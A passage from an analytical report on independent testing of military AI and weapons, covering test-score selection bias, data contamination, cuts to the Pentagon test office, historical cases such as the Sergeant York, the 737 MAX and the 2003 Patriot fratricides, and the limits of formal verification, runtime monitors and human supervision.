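By law, the director of the Pentagon test office can advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it. This limit matters more for AI than for tanks because developers choose the training data, and which version of a model to keep, long before operational testing starts. An evaluator who arrives after that has to reconstruct those decisions from whatever records the developer kept. If the drone's manufacturer holds the training pictures on its own servers, the department's records may not include them.

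### An honest developer with five test sets

Independence would be useful even if every developer were honest. Suppose a developer's model classifies 80 per cent of vehicles correctly, and the developer tests it on five sets of 100 pictures. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so they might be 75, 78, 80, 82 and 85 per cent.

The developer looks into the low scores and finds some mislabelled pictures in one set and a dirty lens in another. These are real problems, so the developer drops those sets and reports the best score, 85, even though nobody looked as hard for problems in the set that produced it.

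On average, the highest of five such scores is about 1.16 standard deviations above the true figure, which here means 84.6 per cent. By reporting that score, the developer overstates the drone's accuracy by more than four points, even though the score is real.

Reporting only the best result from several test sets can decide whether the drone passes. If the contract requires 85 per cent accuracy, a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching that on a single set and about a 50 per cent chance on the best of five. The best of twenty results will be about 87 per cent on average.

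An evaluator with one unseen set of 100 pictures removes this bias, because there is no other score to choose. The score will average 80 per cent over many such tests, but any single score could easily fall anywhere from 72 to 88, so an independent result can be unbiased and still a poor guide. The developer's five sets together contain 500 pictures, which would narrow the range to about 3.5 points either side of the true figure. The best evaluator would therefore insist on seeing all five results as well as running a new test.

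Bigger test sets also reduce the bias. With 10,000 pictures in each set, choosing the best of five adds less than half a point to the score. The bias is worst where testing is expensive and each set is small, as in most live trials of military equipment.

The developer could remove the bias without an independent evaluator by naming the test set in advance or publishing every score. But a buyer would still have to trust that there were only five tests. The fourth premise is therefore too strong as stated. Independent evaluators need to know how many tests the developer ran and what happened in each, but they don't have to run every test themselves.

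### When the test is in the training data

Large test sets do not protect against contamination, which occurs when test cases get into the training data. Suppose 30 of 100 test pictures were also in the training set, and the model has in effect memorised them. It gets all 30 right and 56 of the other 70, so it scores 86 per cent overall but only 80 per cent on the pictures that were not in the training set. If the same proportion of a 10,000-picture test set had leaked, the overall score would still be about 86 per cent.

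Developers can let training and test data overlap by accident. Two teams might buy pictures from the same supplier, or one drone flight might provide hundreds of nearly identical frames that end up in both the training and test sets. The unseen test set that Manual 5000.101 requires avoids this problem, but testers have to keep it secret, because it loses some of its value each time a developer gets a score, adjusts the model and asks for another.

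Evidence from civilian research suggests that repeated use of one test set may do less damage than this implies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two famous image collections. On the new test set for ImageNet, the larger collection, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but those that had done best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that researchers had not simply fitted their models to the old test.

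That result supports the use of new tests, even though it weakens the case against developers. Slightly harder pictures lowered scores by 11 points, much more than the four or five points that came from choosing the best of five sets. An evaluator who photographs a different road in a different month might learn more from the change of scene than from keeping the pictures secret.

### What people want from a test

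The people involved also have a stake in the result. The contractor wants the next order. The programme manager has promised a date, and may have moved to another job by the time anyone finds out that a drone mistakes buses for troop carriers. Neither has to falsify anything to get a favourable result, because testing always involves judgement.

Suppose the drone classifies 80 out of 100 vehicles correctly, and a quarter of the trials involve a minor technical fault, such as a weak radio link. Suppose also that the drone is right 80 per cent of the time with or without a fault. A strict tester who discarded all 25 faulty trials would be left with 60 correct out of 75, which is still 80 per cent. A programme manager who investigated only the 20 failures would find five with a technical fault and could defend discarding each one. That would raise the score to 80 out of 95, or 84 per cent.

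Independent evaluators have interests of their own. Like the officials who approve jammers, they risk more by passing bad equipment than by delaying good equipment, so they may ask for another month of trials when the existing evidence is good enough. Evaluators who publish mainly about faults also have an incentive to find them. The remedy is to agree beforehand on the pass mark, the reasons for discarding a trial and the date when testing ends, and to hold evaluators to those rules as much as developers.

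### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 for the measure that set up the Pentagon test office. Accounts differ on what prompted it. In a letter to Hegseth published in August, members of the two armed services committees attributed it to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York gun (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* traces the office to the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Army did not complete a test programme for the Bradley until late in its development, when the vehicle could no longer meet its requirements for weight, crossing water or the number of soldiers it carried.

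The Sergeant York had two radar-guided 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis and was meant to protect armoured units from aircraft. The Army ordered it into production in 1982, before the test office existed. In 1985 John Krings, the office's first director, reported on a more realistic set of trials. He found that the gun improved on the older Vulcan but did not adequately protect troops in simulated combat and broke down too often. Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, cancelled it that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion.

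Army leaders had supported the gun for years, and a finding that it beat the Vulcan might have been enough for them to keep it. Krings judged it by whether it protected the troops, and he reported to the Secretary and Congress instead of the Army. That probably made the gun easier to cancel, but the press had also been mocking it for some time, and newer Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond its range. An independent evaluation in 1981 might have saved much more money, although nobody can know whether the Army would have listened.

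The Bradley's later history shows that a good reporting line achieves little without control of the test. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary's staff, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. Army researchers preferred to test components and use computer models. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton complains that they planned to fill the fuel tanks with water. He did not work for the Army, so he could object to senior officials. But the Army owned the vehicles and the range, and its laboratory carried out the tests.

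Congress responded in 1986 with a law requiring realistic live-fire tests of such vehicles before full production. The Army eventually did more realistic tests, and later Bradleys had more armour and liners to catch flying fragments. Burton's book is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, and some of the Army's researchers reasonably argued that destroying a vehicle gives them only one result. But tests with water in the fuel tanks could not show whether the fuel would catch fire, and an evaluator with authority over the test could have insisted on using fuel.

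### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

In civil aviation, the FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any government inspector, but they are paid by the company whose design they are approving.

Boeing used this system to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS (which did not use a learned model) repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave it a wrong reading, and the pilots could not regain control.

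During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA engineers said they had not known about this revision. An international review panel had concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in such roles who responded said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft.

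The FAA was formally independent throughout, so the case is weaker proof than is often claimed that a company should never approve its own product. The FAA did not have enough access, and the Boeing employees who did were not independent enough. More outsiders would have achieved little if they had been given the old description of MCAS. An evaluator with the latest design and the authority to ask what would happen if one sensor failed would have had a much better chance of finding the fault.

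In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to company employees but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and the law penalises company supervisors who interfere with them. An army cannot match AI developers' number of engineers, so it could similarly let a developer's own staff run most of the tests, provided that it approves those people, protects them and gets their raw results.

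### Is independent testing slow and redundant?

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth signed an order to reorganise the Pentagon test office. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and held back the rapid deployment of weapons. He cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. He also ended almost all of its contractor support within a week, which removed another 100 to 200 people. He estimated the total savings at $300 million a year. The director could ask for some of the money back after 60 days.

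Some who value the office agree with part of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who had earlier run Pentagon acquisition, thought the office added value but was burdensome. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, predicted that after such deep cuts the staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission", but he also acknowledged that the office did many things no statute required, such as promoting new testing methods.

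Critics who call testing slow conflate two kinds of delay. One comes from testing itself, such as a three-month wait for an available test range. The other comes from fixing faults that testing finds, such as the three months engineers might need to stop the drone from flagging every bus. Without the test, the brigade would have had the drone earlier and discovered the fault at the front.

In 2011 and 2014, the test office examined major programmes that had fallen behind schedule. It found that faults discovered in testing had caused delays much more often than difficulties in carrying out the tests. The office was investigating a complaint about itself, so a sceptic might discount the result. GAO, which has no such stake, found in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) that the office had few serious disputes with the services and that its oversight added only limited cost and time.

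Neither study settles the matter for AI. They covered ships, aircraft and vehicles that took a decade or more to develop, so a few extra months of testing made little difference. A drone's software could become obsolete in that time. The studies also relied on recorded delays, so they could easily have missed the hours programme staff spent on paperwork for testers.

When testers join a programme may matter more than whom they work for. Testers who first see a drone when it is nearly finished will find its faults at the stage when they take longest to correct. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in short repeated rounds and keep asking users what they think. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of them, according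 to the letter to Hegseth.

We can check the claim that independent testing is redundant by using the earlier arithmetic for deciding whether to test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the drone has a serious defect, and the developer's tests find 70 per cent of such defects. If the drone passes, the chance that it still has one falls to 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7 per cent. Now suppose that an independent test would find 70 per cent of the remaining defects, and that running it would do harm of 10 in the commander's unit.

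The second test saves about 5 units of harm if a defect would do 100, which is not worth the test's cost, but it saves about 49 if a defect would do 1,000, which is well worth it. So Hegseth may be right about duplication in low-stakes projects, but his argument does not apply to weapons that could kill dozens of people by mistake.

Those savings also assume that the second test differs from the first. An evaluator who reruns the developer's images through the developer's simulator will miss the same defects, so the second test will add almost nothing, however high the stakes. Anyone who wants to cut redundant testing should find out which tests repeat each other, though this is harder than finding out how many people the testers employ.

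### Expertise and access

A more difficult objection is that independent testers may not know enough. The people who trained a new model usually understand it best. An outsider may test for the wrong weaknesses or accept an explanation that a specialist would reject. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that experts in testing complex weapons are not people the Pentagon can "just grab off the street". He expected AI and complex software to increase the need for such experts.

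Much of the test office's expertise came from contractors, including IDA, whose researchers wrote several of the studies on testing autonomy discussed earlier. Kendall said these engineers had skills that were not readily available elsewhere in the Secretary's office. The order of May 2025 strengthened the objection that independent testers lack AI expertise, because it dismissed experts who advised them.

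IDA also ran the central store of test data. In a June 2026 report on the reorganisation, GAO found that stopping a support contract had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The office had also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to work on classified programmes. The director still had the legal right to see the data during this time, but staff had fewer means of exercising it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own store of digital test data.

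Seniority affects access too, because a general can more easily ignore an email from a junior analyst than one from an official of similar rank. The reorganisation abolished the deputy directors' posts, which had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the government's highest rank of career officials. According to GAO findings quoted in the August letter, these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

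Testers who work alongside developers gain expertise but lose some independence. IEEE 1012 allows this trade-off in a variant called integrated verification. The evaluators keep a separate budget and management, but they have less technical independence because they work closely with developers to give them rapid feedback.

One answer is to split the testers into two groups. The first could work with the drone's developers from the start and help them find faults. The second could stay away from the developers, build the secret test set and write the final report. It would need the first group's notes to know where to look, but would have no obligations to the developers. This takes more people than a single team, so it makes most sense for weapons that could do great harm or that an army plans to buy in large numbers.

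### What the cuts left

Sources disagree about how many people the office had before the order. The tables in GAO's June report list 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025. The August letter gives a figure of 126, citing the same report. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff, presumably the people actually working there. By any of these figures, the order removed well over half of the civilian staff.

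| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, which brought it to about half its earlier size. Cyber assessment was almost back to its former strength, but land and expeditionary warfare had five posts, down from 19.

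The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list grew from 237 in the 2021 financial year to 265 in 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. GAO reports that several factors contributed to the drop, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. Removing finished or minor programmes from the list may have been sensible even without the cuts.

Even so, the remaining staff have more to do. The office had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order. With 173 programmes, it had nearly six per post in June 2025 and nearly four in January 2026. These averages are a rough measure of workload, because a nuclear submarine takes more work than a radio and some posts are administrative. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

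These staff also thought the cuts made it more likely that soldiers would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) leads with this warning. The staff have an obvious interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a defective weapon that had reached soldiers undetected. But undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

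The bigger gap in oversight may be programmes on the faster purchasing routes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year to oversee more programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. An AI-enabled drone that an army wants soon is a likely candidate for such a route, so independent evaluators may never assess it.

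Outsiders can also learn less from the office than before. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the August letter. LaPlante had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press picks up the office's annual report and Congress pays attention. If only officials can read a finding, the evaluator depends on them to act on it.

### What Congress might change

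Congress has already tried to protect the office's budget. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year requires the Secretary to request sufficient money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and for contracts with research centres such as IDA. The August letter argues that the Secretary has not met this requirement. But what counts as sufficient is a matter of opinion, and the Secretary prepares the request.

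The House and Senate have taken different approaches to the 2027 act. In June the House Armed Services Committee proposed requiring the director to have enough deputy directors, all from the Senior Executive Service, to supervise the office's work. The text on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor sets no minimum number of deputies and does not mention the analysts below them. The proposal would restore some of the office's standing with generals but might leave the deputies with few people to supervise.

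Another section of the House committee's bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to certify each year whether the services' and defence agencies' proposed budgets for developmental testing were adequate. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about any that were not, which would make it harder to underfund developmental testing without Congress knowing. However, the same under secretary is in charge of AI adoption and of the board that looks for requirements to waive. A third provision would create a directory of test sites, including private ones, that the department and its contractors could use. It could shorten the wait for a range, which is one of the delays that testing does cause.

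In the Senate committee's bill, neither the title on research and testing nor the one on the department's organisation has a section named after the test office. The bill would instead change an alternative testing pathway that Congress created in the 2026 act, replacing a reference to "software and covered hardware" with one to the department's software acquisition pathways (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).

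The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of opinion on weapons testing. A motion to bring the Senate version to the floor failed despite a vote of 50 to 46, according to the watchdog POGO. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill as of 17 November. Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

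## Proof, runtime limits and human supervision as substitutes

Whatever Congress decides about the Pentagon test office, independent evaluators will probably remain scarce, so it matters how much of their work other methods could do. Some methods are meant to make a system acceptable without testing it in many situations. Engineers can prove properties of its software, add a device that takes over when the system nears a limit, or have a person check what it does. According to the fifth premise, no other method can replace independent evaluation on its own.

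### How a proof covers inputs nobody tested

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Suppose the road-searching drone correctly labels a grey picture of a school bus, 100 pixels by 100, and the brigade wants to know whether slight changes in the light could alter the answer. If each pixel can brighten by one step, darken by one step or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions of the picture, or about 10⁴⁷⁷¹. Testers could never run them all, but a verification tool might prove that the drone labels every version a bus.

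The tool works with ranges instead of single pictures. Many networks consist of simple units that add up their inputs, pass on the total if it is positive, and otherwise pass on zero. Suppose a toy network has one input, x, ranging from −1 to 1. One unit passes on x if x is positive, and another passes on −x if x is negative. The network subtracts both results from 1.5 and outputs "bus" if the score is above zero.

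Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so at first the tool can guarantee only that the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1, or −0.5, which doesn't prove the property. The tool then splits the range in two. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The same holds, with the units swapped, when x is between 0 and 1. The network therefore outputs "bus" for every possible x. If the property were false, the tool would look for a counterexample, a particular x that breaks it.

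Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in theory need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid nearly all of this splitting by calculating tighter ranges.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The best-known networks in this field come from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, in which 45 networks of 300 units each choose the advice. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options, from carrying on to turning hard left or right. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the network must not advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

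Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools can now settle all 186 standard checks, each within 116 seconds. The tools proved that the network obeyed the rule in 139 cases and found inputs for which it broke the rule in the other 47.

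The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 checks in the main track, including all 18 on an image network with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. A simple tool, meant to show what non-specialists could achieve, settled 46 per cent, which might encourage a test office that has lost its specialists.

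The image results cover less than a reader might assume from these numbers. Each check on the big network covers one picture and slightly altered versions of it, in some cases with only a single pixel changed, so 18 such proofs don't establish how the network will label a different picture.

The networks did badly on the competition's traffic-sign problems, which are closer to the drone's task. In ordinary tests they recognised between 82 and 96 per cent of German road signs. The competition's 45 checks used three pictures for each of three networks and five sizes of pixel change. The winning tool found a counterexample in 36 of the checks and proved robustness in none.

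Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition sorted small pictures correctly about 84 per cent of the time. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a tool could prove that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, sorted only 57 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the tool could prove its answers for only 35 per cent. A brigade would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy in a drone in exchange for proof that its answers are stable.

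### What an evaluator would still check

Verification tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. On two small vision transformers, a newer type of network, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties, while the tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. ACT may be right, but the people who set these problems had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the rest may not expose a faulty proof. An evaluator would want a second tool to confirm ACT's result.

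The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Even so, an evaluator might hesitate to approve a weapon based on an AI-written program's finding that a neural network is sound. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check.

The drone's computer can also cause errors, because computers differ in how they round numbers. A rounding difference alone can change the label of an input very close to a boundary. The evaluator therefore has to confirm that the drone carries the network the engineers verified and that its hardware gives the same answers.

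An evaluator also has to ask whether the engineers proved the right property. Engineers can write "the two aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart" as a formula, because distance is a number. To prove it, they need a mathematical model of the aircraft as well as the network, since the distance also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns after getting the advice. Testers then have to compare that model with real flights. In one set of competition problems, two tools settled all 80 checks on whether a controller would keep a quadcopter stable. A small neural network, trained to approximate how a quadcopter moves in two dimensions, represented the quadcopter in those checks.

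Nobody can write a formula that determines from pixels whether someone is a combatant, because that depends on which side they belong to and what they are doing. There is no formula for recognising a school bus either, which is why developers trained a model on examples. Engineers can prove only the weaker claim that the network gives the same label to every picture close to one that a person has already labelled. Fog, a new camera angle or a tarpaulin over the bus's roof would each produce a picture far outside that set. NVIDIA's view that no known formal method can demonstrate correctness still seems right for image recognition.

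One partial solution is a program that generates realistic changes. Six tools settled all 72 checks on pictures of handwritten digits that a generator had slanted in various ways. A fog generator might make similar checks possible for the drone, but somebody would have to fly in real fog to find out whether the generated fog resembles it.

Proof saves much more testing in the parts of the drone that do not need to recognise anything. In DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which the Department of Defense cites in its guidebook on autonomous systems, researchers rebuilt an uncrewed helicopter's software around components with proven security properties. Hired attackers who already controlled the helicopter's camera software could not reach its flight controls. Small controllers also suit formal proof. Three competition tools settled all 12 checks on control systems with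 two to six inputs, over the whole permitted range of conditions, and found that half of the systems broke their rules. For functions like these, an evaluator can skip much of the sampling and concentrate on the sensors and the model of the vehicle.

### Stopping at a limit

Engineers use formal verification to try to prove in advance that a system will never do something dangerous. With runtime assurance, they accept that it might, so they add a trusted monitor and a simple backup controller that can take over. The Department of Defense calls this a deterministic "wrapper", which always gives the same response to the same inputs. The monitor does not depend on how the system it watches works, so it can protect an aircraft whose neural network nobody fully understands.

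The best flight evidence comes from a system that protects human pilots. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to stop fighters from flying into the ground. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat land at 200 metres per second, and so losing 100 metres of height every second. In simplified form, with invented figures, one cycle goes like this:

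1. Sense: the monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and angle, and looks up the height of the ground on a digital map.
2. Predict: it calculates how much height a recovery would use if it began now. Rolling the wings level might take 1.5 seconds, which costs 150 metres, and pulling out of the dive costs about another 140.
3. Compare: with a safety margin of 30 metres, the recovery has to begin no lower than 320 metres above the ground. At 400 metres the monitor does nothing.
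4. Switch: less than a second later the aircraft reaches 320 metres, and the backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls up.
5. Hand back: once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

The 140 metres comes from a standard formula, v²(1 − cos θ)/a, where v is the speed, θ is the angle of the dive and a is the upward acceleration. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the pull as 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, so a is about 39 metres per second squared.

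The monitor is designed to act only at the last moment. One design rule listed by Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots often fly low deliberately, and they would soon start overriding a monitor that kept interrupting them.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, possibly because it counted later. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths from such crashes. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16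 pilot deaths.

Both organisations helped to develop the system, and a list of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But some of the saves are hard to dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an allied pilot who passed out during a training manoeuvre and survived because Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright. The monitor also needed independent testers. The 416th Flight Test Squadron, whose members the pilot later met, had tested it before the Air Force began installing it and was still testing fixes for problems that had come up in service when they met.

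### How much testing a monitor saves

Suppose an army wants to show that an AI pilot will hit the ground in fewer than one flight in a million. By the zero-failure formula, testers would need about 3 million flights without a crash. With a monitor on board, they could instead show that the AI pilot heads for the ground in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, and that the monitor fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such dives. Each claim takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so the two together take 5,990. Testers could run most of the monitor's trials by diving a simulated aircraft at simulated hills.

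This works only if the two kinds of failure are independent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. Suppose the AI pilot also uses GPS, and that GPS faults cause a tenth of its dives and also blind the monitor. If both systems only just meet their targets, the aircraft will crash about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often as the army thought. Armies routinely jam GPS in war, so the evaluator would have to test for this case.

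Each hazard also needs its own limit. A terrain map does not show other aircraft, so engineers built a second system to prevent collisions in the air and then combined the two. Testers have to check what the combined system does when climbing to avoid a hill would put the aircraft in another jet's path. The Department of Defense calls it a "significant challenge" to define a safety boundary that depends on many variables and to check it in real time. It also points out that the monitor makes the system more complex and must itself be checked.

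Handing over control can itself be dangerous. Bowers and Thomas studied this in 2023, before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control, using a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. According to the Department of Defense's summary, they found another 50 safety-critical issues after the programme had completed its mandatory safety reviews, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The aircraft's built-in flight limits were inadequate, some procedures for passing control between the human and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might have been unsafe.

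### Why a monitor cannot check identity

A runtime monitor has to sense the hazard reliably, and the backup controller needs a safe action to take. Ground collision avoidance usually meets both conditions, but target identification seldom meets either. If a drone misclassifies a school bus as a troop carrier, the monitor can catch the mistake only if it can recognise the bus. If engineers could build a monitor that recognised buses more reliably than the drone does, they would use it as the drone's classifier.

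They could still add a second classifier and have the drone flag any disagreement. But the second would also contain a learned model, so it would need much the same testing as the first and might make the same mistakes. The Department of Defense suggests that monitors may use machine learning to detect anomalies. Such a monitor may be useful, but it is no longer the simple, trusted component that made runtime assurance attractive.

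Whether a system has a safe fallback depends on its mission. The road-searching drone can show a doubtful vehicle as "unknown", though this means missing some targets. A battery that defends a city against missiles has no such option, because holding fire may let a missile kill the people it protects.

Monitors can still limit where and when a mistake does harm. Engineers could use them to stop an armed drone from attacking outside a set area, within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or more than an hour after launch. Enforcing these limits requires only the drone's position, a map and a clock. But the drone could still mistakenly attack a bus on the road that the brigade sent it to search.

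### Why error rates do not simply multiply

For target identification, the usual safeguard is a person. Directive 3000.09 requires room for human judgment over the use of force, and the drone's operator decides whether to fire. If the drone mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles and the operator catches 90 per cent of those mistakes, only 0.5 per cent of vehicles end up with the wrong label. If the operator tends to trust the machine and catches 40 per cent, 3 per cent do, which is six times as many. (All the figures are invented.)

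The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but an evaluator needs to know how the 90 per cent was obtained. An operator who recognises 90 per cent of vehicles in ordinary video will not necessarily catch 90 per cent of the drone's mistakes, because many of those mistakes involve vehicles that are hard for anyone to see.

Suppose the drone makes 50 mistakes among 1,000 vehicles, 40 of them in glare. The operator recognises 90 per cent of vehicles in clear light but only 30 per cent in glare. The operator therefore catches 9 of the 10 mistakes in clear light and 12 of the 40 in glare. That leaves 29 mistakes, or 2.9 per cent of the vehicles, even though the operator does not overtrust the drone.

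Operators also change correct answers. Let e be the drone's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches, and r the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly changes. The error rate of the pair is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose a drone makes the wrong decision in 5 per cent of cases, and its operator corrects 90 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the drone's correct decisions. The combined error rate is 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the 0.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the drone's error rate by the share of errors the operator misses. The operator still cuts the drone's error rate by about half, but introduces most of the errors that remain.

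A more accurate drone can make the drone and its operator less accurate together. Suppose an update cuts the drone's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, and the operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 50 per cent of them instead of 90. If we ignore correct answers that the operator wrongly changes, the combined error rate rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The evaluator therefore has to measure c again after each update.

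Sparrow and colleagues warn that some machine decisions may happen too fast or too far away for a person to oversee. They also mention a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's experimental cars killed a pedestrian at night with a safety driver on board. The National Transportation Safety Board later reported that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the driver to intervene. Uber had in effect replaced a runtime limit with human supervision, but the system was not designed to alert the driver, who was looking at a phone.

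Human supervision can also increase the amount of testing needed. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the number of combinations grows even faster when people and machines share the work of perceiving and deciding. They found no theory that designers could use to divide that work, so they recommend early experiments with real operators.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and can recommend an engagement or carry one out. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification covered missiles from around the world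 and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

The Patriot's crew checked for the Tornado's identification signal and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The crew were a weak check on the computer because they depended on it for most of what they knew about the target, and the missing signal deprived both of evidence that could have corrected a mistake.

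On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told the crews to ready their launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

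The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its findings on the Patriot in 2005. It counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. As with the drone on a road full of civilian traffic, even a low error rate matters when nearly everything in view is friendly. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. (Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so this is only a rough guide.)

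The board thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it wanted operators to have more control. The identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, the board found, but nobody had properly fixed the problem.

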